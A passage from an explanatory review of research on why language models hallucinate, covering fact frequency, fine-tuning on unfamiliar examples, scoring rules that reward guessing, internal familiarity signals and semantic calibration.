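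Miscalibration doesn't always reduce hallucination, though. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but don't require the model to be calibrated. They show that a model will, with high probability, hallucinate if it still generates statements from outside its training data. To avoid this, a model has to move probability back to statements it has seen, as T5-small did, or to abstentions. Collecting more data is not enough by itself.

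The theorems don't make hallucination inevitable, as Kalai and Vempala say explicitly, because a model can avoid errors by being miscalibrated. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. If real text gives the birthday 90% of the time, this model has a calibration gap of 0.9, and the lower bound on its errors falls below zero. A model that only recites its error-free training text also makes no errors, and its calibration gap equals the probability of the unseen text that it never produces. Neither model would be very useful, but post-training can teach a model to abstain only where it lacks knowledge, and a search tool can supply the missing fact. However, tests that give no credit for abstaining encourage developers to build models that guess.

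### Fact frequency and accuracy

Real models usually need to see a fact more than once to remember it, unlike the theory's ideal learner. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into pretraining data and tracked the probability the model gave them. The model's knowledge grew through many small updates, which gradually faded unless the fact appeared again. Rare facts should therefore be less certain than common ones even when they are not missing altogether.

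In early work from 2022, Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on a question was strongly correlated with the number of training documents that contained the relevant entity, according to *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026). Counting documents requires access to the training data, which most companies keep secret. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used OLMo 7B, whose training corpus is public. They tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the documents that mention both parts of each fact, such as "France" and "Paris".

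After 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the probability that the model recalled a fact rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the fact's frequency in the training data, with a correlation of 0.93. The correlation was weak after 41 billion tokens but strong by about 125 billion. Recall was nearly perfect for Russian facts that appeared in more than 1,000 documents.

Frequency predicts less well whether a model will recall an individual fact. Liu and colleagues looked for the frequency cut-off in each language that best separated the facts a model recalled from those it didn't. In English, the best cut-off was 108 documents, which classified 82% of facts correctly. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting that it would recall all of them would have been almost as accurate. In Spanish and French, the best cut-offs classified only 60% and 64% of facts correctly.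 The model recalled many facts that were rare in those languages, probably because it had learned them from English text containing the same names.

The counts are also approximate, because a document can mention France and Paris without stating that Paris is the capital. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) uses a stricter method that counts by sentence instead of by document and includes alternative names, such as "Boeing" for "Boeing Commercial Airplanes".

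Larger models remember more of the facts that are rare in their training data. Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked whether each work existed, was relevant and was cited with the right details. Among 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, size explained 42% of the variation in quality, and the number of publications on the topic explained another 18%. In their fitted curve, multiplying a model's parameters by ten improves quality about as much as multiplying the topic's publications by 1,600. The publication count is only a stand-in for the unknown training data, and the study can't prove that frequency causes better recall.

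Model size didn't remove the difference between common and rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The smallest models defaulted to common patterns. Qwen3 8B gave at least one first author the surname Smith in each of the 24 topics. A model that lacks a specific fact can still use the frequencies of the general category, and Smith is a very common surname.

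A model may have learned a rare fact even if it gives a wrong answer about it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave models the text of an article up to the fact and checked whether the models could supply it by continuing the text or answering a question. They then asked the models four questions about each fact without the article.

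| Gemini 3 Pro | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied with the article's text | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Of those, recalled without it | 63.3% | 84.6% |

Rare facts here come from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, and popular ones from the most-viewed fifth. The model seems to have stored nearly all the rare facts but often couldn't recall them from the question alone. Part of this contrast comes from the scoring, which required success on only one of the two tasks with the article but on all four questions without it, so small differences per question could add up to a large gap. Still, writing a chain of thought first raised recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, a gain that an ideal learner with no record of the facts could not make.

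### Confidence on rare facts

Measurements suggest that current models are less well calibrated on rare facts than the theory assumes, because their confidence doesn't fall in proportion to their accuracy. *I-CALM* (2026) sorted questions by how often people view the Wikipedia page of the entity each one is about. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini gave more false answers and were worse calibrated on the least-viewed third than on the most-viewed third. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes errors increasing as facts become more obscure, without a proportional drop in confidence.

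A model can have low entropy on an unfamiliar fact and still be well calibrated. Birthdays are spread almost evenly over the year, but for most kinds of facts, some answers are much more common than others. If the only information a model has about a footballer is that he plays in Brazil, it should give a high probability to his being Brazilian. It will be confidently wrong about the few foreign players, but its probabilities can still be right on average.

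*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined errors that models made with at least 95% confidence, which should be rare in a calibrated model. When the fact was obscure, the correct token typically ranked 42nd for Mistral-7B and 16th for Qwen-8B, compared with fifth or sixth for common facts. In about a third of Mistral's confident errors on obscure facts, the correct token ranked outside the top 100. Sampling again would almost always produce another wrong answer, and often the same one. The paper attributes these errors to gaps in the models' knowledge combined with the effects of post-training, so the errors don't show how confident the base models would have been.

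## What a model answers when the input is unfamiliar

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, but each had the form of a correct one.

"PGGB" was an unfamiliar input for these models because the question, though of an ordinary kind, required knowledge they lacked. A model in this position could also reply "I don't know". Its response depends largely on post-training and on how developers score the results.

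### The best blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed an explanation based on fine-tuning, in which developers train a base model further on a smaller set of examples. If an example is familiar, the base model already has useful associations between the question and the answer, and training can build on them. If it is unfamiliar, the model has little to build on. Training can still reduce the loss by teaching the model what kind of response such questions usually have. The best response that ignores the question is

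P_unf = argmin over P of the sum of L(P, sᵢ)

The sum covers all the unfamiliar training examples. L is the loss, and sᵢ is the training signal for example i, either a target answer or a reward. "Argmin" means the distribution P that makes the sum smallest. Kang and colleagues call P a blind guess because it must be the same for every question. They hypothesize that a model learns this guess for unfamiliar training examples and returns to it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

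With cross-entropy loss, the best blind guess matches the frequencies of the target answers among the unfamiliar examples, just as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 was the best prediction after the prefix in the earlier example. Suppose the target is B for half of the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions and C for the other half. A model that gives all four letters equal probability has a loss of 1.39 nats per question. Splitting the probability evenly between B and C halves this to 0.69. To do better, the model would have to learn something about the individual questions.

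To test the hypothesis, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023. They first measured how unfamiliar each question was to the base model. For MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, they used the probability the base model assigned to the correct letter. For TriviaQA, they sampled 12 answers to each question and counted the wrong ones.

Researchers trained two models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. For the first model, the target answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For the second, the targets were spread evenly for familiar questions, but for unfamiliar ones half were B and half were C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's average probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% each for B and C. The second model moved towards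 B and C even on questions where the correct answer was A or D.

A model that gives four letters equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that divides its probability equally between B and C has an entropy of 1 bit. Both models came from the same base model, so the second model's lower entropy reflects the answers in the fine-tuning data rather than more information about the correct answer.

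On TriviaQA, the researchers trained three models:

- The first had the correct answer as its target for every question. On unfamiliar test questions, it gave more and more false answers.
- The second had correct answers for familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones. It increasingly answered "I don't know" as test questions became less familiar.
- The third had as many "I don't know" targets as the second, but on randomly chosen questions. It abstained at about the same rate whether or not a question was familiar.

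The second and third models both learned to abstain, but only the second learned when to do it, because its "I don't know" targets coincided with gaps in the base model's knowledge. The first model's training data contained no false statements, but the correct answers to unfamiliar questions still taught the model to produce a name or a date when it had no information.

The same problem can affect longer answers. Kang and colleagues illustrate it with fine-tuning examples that include details the base model may not know. A model trained on these examples gives detailed responses that contain errors, while a model trained on examples without those details gives shorter responses with fewer errors. Careful, detailed example answers can therefore encourage a model to make things up.

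According to Kang and colleagues, earlier work found that the predictions of ordinary neural networks, which have no separate pretraining stage, similarly drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. That constant reflects the whole training set. In a fine-tuned language model, the default reflects the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, which may be a small part of all the text the model has processed.

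The direct evidence is limited to one small model, fine-tuned on one task at a time. Developers now train models on a much wider mix of tasks, so a current model may have different defaults for different kinds of request. The measure of familiarity is also crude because it counts a question as unfamiliar if the base model gets it wrong, whether the model has no information or has learned a popular misconception.

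### Rewards for guessing and abstaining

In reinforcement learning, a model receives rewards instead of target answers, so its best blind guess is the response with the highest average reward over the unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with two reward schemes. Both gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, but abstaining scored −3 in the first scheme and 0 in the second. To abstain, the model could choose a fifth option, E, on MMLU or answer "I don't know" on TriviaQA.

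If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

An answer with probability p of being correct earns 5p − 3 on average. In the first scheme, abstaining earns −3, so the model should guess whenever p is above zero. In the second, abstaining earns 0, so the model should answer only if p is above 0.6. A random choice among four letters is right a quarter of the time and earns −1.75 on average, which is better than abstaining in the first scheme but worse in the second. On unfamiliar questions, models trained with the first scheme increasingly guessed at random, while those trained with the second increasingly abstained.

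The first scheme is equivalent to ordinary accuracy scoring. Adding 3 to each reward and dividing by 5 gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, without changing which response is best. Developers who reward only correct answers are therefore training models to guess, even if they don't intend to.

Answers often can't be checked automatically, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score them. Reward models also have to score answers about unfamiliar facts. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to give 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones. On unfamiliar test cases, the scores drifted towards 1 when all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, and towards 0 when they were all wrong.

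A reward model that drifts towards 1 gives high scores to invented facts, which trains the language model to invent more of them. A reward model that drifts towards 0 is less harmful, since it mainly discourages claims it can't assess. Kang and colleagues therefore built "conservative" reward models, which avoid scoring unfamiliar claims too highly. In tests on biographies and on book and film plots, training with these reward models produced factual responses more reliably than training with standard ones.

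### Signals of familiarity inside a model

A model can abstain selectively only if something in its activations differs between familiar and unfamiliar questions. Ahdritz and colleagues found such information in a small LLaMA model, where a simple classifier could distinguish missing knowledge from open-ended text. Other researchers have identified some of the components involved.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues examined Google's Gemma 2 models using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active when the text named a film, city, song or athlete that the model could recall facts about, and others were active for names it could not recall facts about. When the researchers amplified an unknown-entity feature in the chat version, the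 model more often declined to answer. Amplifying a known-entity feature made it more likely to invent details about unknown entities. The features came from the base model, which suggests that post-training linked refusal to a signal that already existed after pretraining.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, describes a mechanism that leads Claude 3.5 Haiku to decline questions about unfamiliar names. According to the paper, features that lead the model to decline are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about Michael Batkin, an invented person. The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he didn't write.

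Other components affect how spread out the next-token distribution is. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo et al., 2024) describes two kinds in models with up to 7 billion parameters. One kind, entropy neurons, acts through a normalisation step just before the output, which scales all the logits up or down together. This changes the model's confidence but not the ranking of the tokens. In the earlier "So long and thanks for" example, halving the four logits would lower the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.35 and raise that of "that" from 0.08 to 0.15.

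Token-frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is in the training data. They can move the output distribution towards the overall frequencies of tokens, the best prediction for a model that knew nothing about the context. This resembles the blind guess that Kang and colleagues describe, but for single tokens in ordinary text. It also fits the birthday-party problem in *The Direction of Ignorance*, where a Llama model reached the right answer after researchers reduced its bias towards very common tokens.

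These findings show that some models have internal signals related to familiarity, and that changing the signals changes the answers. The findings don't provide a reliable detector of missing knowledge. How much a model relies on the signals depends on its training, and developers choose their training methods partly based on test scores.

### How scoring decides when to guess

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for an error. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − L(1 − p) points on average. This is better than abstaining when

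p > L / (1 + L)

Kalai and colleagues call this value the correctness threshold, t. With no penalty, t is zero, and any guess is worthwhile. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. Kang and colleagues' second reward scheme has a penalty of L = 1.5 once its rewards are divided by 2, which gives the 60% threshold found above.

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for abstaining and none for an error. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, for example, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t converts the scores to the system with negative marks.

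Most tests don't penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer, because abstaining always earns zero and at least one other response has some chance of being right. For example, a model that knows nothing about 1,000 people's birthdays can expect to get about three right by guessing and none by abstaining, and the wrong guesses don't lower its score.

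The researchers also examined ten evaluations used in influential leaderboards. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response that may contain factual errors. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a plausible answer with a false statement in it, so even WildBench may encourage guessing.

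Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, also reports calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure hallucination. If a model states 0% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated when all its answers are wrong, and has the worst possible calibration error when they are all correct, even though it never hallucinates in that case. Calibration helps a model decide when to abstain, but it doesn't make the model abstain.

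Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect of accuracy scoring. Kalai and colleagues tested them on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without mentioning scoring and then after telling them that abstaining would earn no points.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
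| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the models were not told how answers would be scored, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 for each error, o4-mini would have scored −56 points out of 100, compared with −5 for GPT-5-mini. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate.

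The table also shows that GPT-5-mini had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have gotten wrong. When it answered an extra 62% of the questions, its accuracy rose by only 6 points, so about one in ten of those answers was right. One added instruction nearly eliminated abstention, so a current model's response to unfamiliar questions can depend on what the prompt asks for, rather than being a single fixed guess as in the simplest version of Kang and colleagues' hypothesis.

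### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in the prompt how a test will score errors and abstentions. They call this an open rubric. With a closed rubric, the prompt doesn't mention the scoring. An open rubric lets a model guess when the test rewards guessing and abstain when it penalizes errors heavily, as students do in exams.

They tested the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to see whether each scoring method would encourage a developer to adopt a simple technique for reducing hallucinations. With this technique, the model answers the question twice, independently, then gives the first answer if it judges the two consistent and abstains otherwise.

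The check relies on guesses tending to vary. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for one birthday. The check can't catch a false answer that the model gives consistently, and it sometimes discards a correct first answer because the second is wrong.

The table shows the average score per question before and after the researchers added the check.

| Model | Unstated, no penalty | Unstated, penalty 1 | Stated, no penalty | Stated, penalty 1 |
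|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, so a developer who judged models by accuracy would reject the check.

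The difference between the first two columns gives the error rate, because the second subtracts one point for each error. Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of questions correctly and about 28% wrongly, so it almost never abstained. With the check, it answered 61% correctly and about 9% wrongly. The check therefore reduced correct answers by 10 percentage points and errors by 19, which is worthwhile if the penalty for an error is more than about half the credit for a correct answer. For GPT-5, the check reduced correct answers by 7 percentage points and errors by 30, so it is worthwhile once the penalty reaches about a quarter of the credit.

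Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess, so it could have correctly answered a fair number of the questions it had declined. Its low accuracy in the first column partly reflects caution, and a leaderboard based on accuracy would understate its knowledge.

When the scoring was stated, the check improved the results of all four models at every penalty. At zero penalty, however, the prompt told the models never to abstain, so the researchers changed the second step to select the better of two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. The small gains at zero penalty therefore show the benefit of choosing between two attempts, not of abstaining.

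The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but they overestimated their chances of being right and still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. The negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of the answers given were correct at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. Those percentages are the confidence levels above which the prompt made answering worthwhile.

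Tests that state their scoring rules have a limitation, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because people rarely specify a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something. A model that responds well to a stated penalty may still guess too often in ordinary use. Measuring how often a model guesses by default requires tests without scoring instructions, and these show large differences between models.

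### How often current models guess

One way to test whether a model guesses is to ask it about things that don't exist. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) gave the names of 200 invented bacterial species to 57 models released between 2023 and 2025. Some names were pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field", and some were invented Latin, such as *Solispira lumina*. The rest combined a real genus or species name with an invented one, as in *Mycobacterium ferrum*.

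The models only had to rate their knowledge of each species as limited, moderate or extensive, or respond "NA" if the species wasn't real or they had no information. The researchers counted any response other than "NA" as a hallucination. Across all models, about a third of responses were hallucinations, but the rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. The rate was 2.5% for GPT-5 and 4% for Grok 4.

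GPT-5 nano is the smallest model in the GPT-5 family, so a model doesn't need a large store of knowledge to get a low rate with invented names. A model that responded "NA" to everything would get a perfect result. Münch and colleagues also asked 22 models about 3,884 real species, and GPT-5 nano responded "NA" to about twice as many of them as most other models did. Part of its success with invented names may therefore come from a general tendency to respond "NA".

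The models' ratings of their own knowledge also differed widely for the real species. GPT-4 rated its knowledge as extensive for 111 species, while the smaller GPT-4o mini did so for 1,391. GPT-4's ratings followed the number of Google results for each species fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4o mini. Google results are only a rough substitute for the amount of text in the training data, but a model whose ratings follow them is at least distinguishing well-documented species from obscure ones.

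The wording of the prompt also mattered. Llama 3 8B claimed knowledge of 98% of the invented species when the prompt was short. A longer prompt that explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer lowered this only to 97.5%, perhaps because the model's training gave it little practice in recognising when to abstain. The rate fell to 74% when the prompt also defined the levels of knowledge by concrete criteria, such as the number of scientific articles.

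For newer models, the best evidence comes from questions that do have answers. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in areas such as law, health and software engineering. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. When the test launched in November 2025, the company reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In October 2026, it introduced version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy and revised ambiguous ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

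The test reports a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't produce the right one, not the share of all its answers that are false. A model that attempts every question and gives no partial answers has a rate of 100%, even if it gets 99% of them right.

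In autumn 2026, the highest rate among leading models was more than ten times the lowest. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

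A model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest guessing rate of these models but was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on the same test. Rates can also change quickly between releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that on the older version of the test, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy. On the new version, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Changes of this size between closely related models suggest that how often a model guesses depends on training choices as well as gaps in knowledge.

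The test also has a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together with the hallucination rate, it gives a rough breakdown of each model's responses.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

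Opus 5.5 gave the most correct answers and the most wrong ones. About a fifth of its answers were wrong, well below its hallucination rate of 50%. Carbon answered more questions correctly than Argon but also had a higher hallucination rate. Carbon may know more or be more willing to answer when unsure, and these figures don't show which.

Which model is best depends on the penalty for an error. With no penalty, Opus 5.5 comes first. Carbon overtakes it when the penalty reaches about 0.6 times the credit for a correct answer, and Argon overtakes Carbon at about four times that credit. At a penalty of 9, Opus 5.5 would score far below zero, while both Gemini models would stay above it. These calculations assume that the models keep answering the same questions. If the prompt stated the penalty, Opus 5.5 might abstain more often, as the four models did on SimpleQA.

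## From token probabilities to confidence in an answer

A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital is Paris". These answers mean the same thing but begin with different tokens, so the model splits the probability among them. If each has a probability of 0.3, the model gives Paris a total probability of 0.9, even though no single wording is likely. Measuring confidence in an open-ended answer therefore requires adding the probabilities of all the ways to phrase it.

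### Counting meanings instead of wordings

An answer can be phrased in too many ways to list, so researchers estimate its total probability by sampling. They ask the model the same question many times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and treat the meaning of the largest group as the model's answer. The share of samples in that group is the semantic confidence.

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Australia ten times.

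| Wording | Samples | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 3 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 2 | Sydney |
| "Melbourne" | 1 | Melbourne |

Seven of the ten samples share the most common meaning, so the semantic confidence is 70%, even though only three share the most common wording. A model is semantically calibrated if its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, and likewise at other levels.

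Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the true share is 70%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points, and 50 samples reduce it to about 6. Temperature also affects the result. If the three cities were single tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would raise Canberra's share to 91% without any change to the model itself.

An earlier measure, semantic entropy, is the entropy of the same groups' shares of the samples. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues made it widely known in a 2024 *Nature* paper on detecting hallucinations. In this example, the entropy is 1.16 bits, compared with 2.25 bits if each wording counts separately. Unlike semantic confidence, which depends only on the largest group, semantic entropy also depends on how the smaller groups divide the remaining samples. Semantic confidence has the advantage that it can be compared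 directly with accuracy.

Both measures depend on how the answers are grouped. A common method uses a second model to judge whether two answers imply each other. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, point out that the groups can change with the order in which the software processes the answers. Grouping by general similarity is also risky, because two statements about the same subject can look alike yet contradict each other. Their method lets an answer belong partly to several groups.

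### Why semantic confidence could match accuracy

The pretraining loss penalises individual tokens without reference to meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues still argue that it should produce semantic calibration, extending their argument that pretraining finds easy corrections to a model's confidence. Only the first of the three steps in this extended argument has a full proof.

Suppose a model has 70% semantic confidence on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every wording of its top answer by 0.86 would lower their total from 70% to 60%, and multiplying the probability of everything else by 1.33 would make up the difference. As in the earlier yes-or-no example, this adjustment would reduce the model's loss by about 0.02 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model has perfectly calibrated semantic confidence if and only if no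 adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. The proof holds for any way of grouping answers, and a more general version covers models that are only close to calibrated.

The second step assumes that pretraining already achieves any such reduction in loss when the adjustment is easy to learn. An earlier theorem by Błasiok and colleagues offers some support. It shows, roughly, that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then applying those adjustments to the best-fitting network of a slightly larger size would reduce its loss very little. But training may not find the best-fitting network.

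The third step is about when the adjustment is easy. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting at the first token, before the answer is complete.

| First token | Chance that the full answer means Canberra | Change in the token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 100% | × 0.86 |
| "The" | 70% | none |
| "Sydney" | 0% | × 1.33 |

The probability of "The" stays the same because the word gives no information about which city will follow, so the model makes the correction later in the sentence. To make these changes, the network has to predict how likely its own finished answer is to mean Canberra, both before it writes anything and after each token. It doesn't need information about which city is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could calculate the adjusted token probabilities from these predictions. The proof shows that a network could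 represent the adjustment simply, but not that it would learn to do so during pretraining.

Together, the steps predict that a base model will be semantically calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. The questions must also resemble the training data. For example, Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

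The theory may also explain why base models are more reliably calibrated than image classifiers, some of which are severely overconfident. Language model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, while classifier developers care more about accuracy and often keep training after the held-out loss has started to rise.

### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. For each question, they sampled 50 responses at a temperature of 1. They prompted the models to give a short answer, a full sentence or, on the maths problems, a chain of thought.

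Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Whether they wrote a word or a sentence made little difference, as the theory predicts, because the wording doesn't affect how well a model can predict the meaning of its answer. Model size also made little difference. Even models with fewer than 1 billion parameters were well calibrated, so their lower accuracy came with lower agreement between samples. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that larger base models were better calibrated, but Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend for semantic confidence.

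They also tested the proposed mechanism more directly by training small adapters, or sets of added parameters, on five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each adapter had to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone, so for chain-of-thought responses it had to do this without generating the reasoning. They trained the adapters on 50 answers sampled from the model for each GSM8K question, without using the answer key, so an adapter could do well by predicting the model's mistakes.

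Five models and three response styles gave 15 cases. When the adapter closely matched the model's answer distribution, the model was also well calibrated. The match was poor in the chain-of-thought cases and when the smallest model wrote full sentences, and calibration was bad in those same cases. This is good evidence for the theory because the closeness of the match predicts calibration without any information about which answers are right. But the evidence comes from one model family and one dataset, and a correlation across 15 cases can't show that poor self-prediction causes poor calibration.

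### How post-training changes confidence

The theory applies only to training with cross-entropy loss, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after training on preferences or rewards. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

A simple calculation shows why rewards push in this direction. Suppose a model can't do better than a 60% chance of being right with answer A and a 40% chance with answer B. If it gives A with probability q and earns 1 point for a correct answer, its average reward is

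0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The reward is highest when q is 1. A model that reached this maximum would answer A every time, with a semantic confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 60%.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B to separate the effects of different kinds of post-training. The first was the base model. The second had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate chosen answers and, like pretraining, uses cross-entropy loss. The third had gone through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

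Xie and colleagues attribute the effect of DPO to its loss function, which depends only on how much the probability of the preferred response has grown relative to that of the rejected one. A model can keep lowering this loss by making its probabilities more extreme, because the loss doesn't require them to match how often an answer is right.

Xie and colleagues also found that imitation training can restore calibration. They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, on seven tasks, using the model's own correct solutions as examples for maths and trivia. The average calibration error, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 16 percentage points to 3. Further reinforcement learning or DPO on the same data made the model's confidence less reliable. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 92.5% to 94.6% after training on the model's own solutions but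 fell to 83.1% after training on the dataset's solutions. The study measured confidence as the probability of an answer label, or of "Yes" when the model is asked whether its answer is correct, so these results don't measure semantic confidence directly.

But imitation training doesn't always preserve calibration. Tan and colleagues used average token probability to measure the confidence of Olmo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. On TriviaQA, the calibration error was 16 points after supervised fine-tuning, 20 after DPO and 21 after reinforcement learning, all higher than the base model's. One possible cause is fine-tuning on examples that go beyond what the model knows. Kang and colleagues found that such examples taught their models to guess.

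The chat format also contributes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

### Chain of thought

A model starting a long calculation usually can't predict the result. This is why reasoning helps, but it also means the condition for semantic calibration isn't met. Nakkiran and colleagues found that, on both sets of maths problems, base models were calibrated when they answered immediately but poorly calibrated when they reasoned first.

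The base models were underconfident in these cases. Suppose 30 of 50 solutions to a problem reach the right number, while the other 20 contain different mistakes that lead to many different wrong numbers. The semantic confidence is only 60%, but the right answer is still by far the most common. If the same happens on nearly every problem, the most common answer is right almost 100% of the time. A user who read only one solution to each problem would get a wrong answer 40% of the time.

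Post-trained models with a chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

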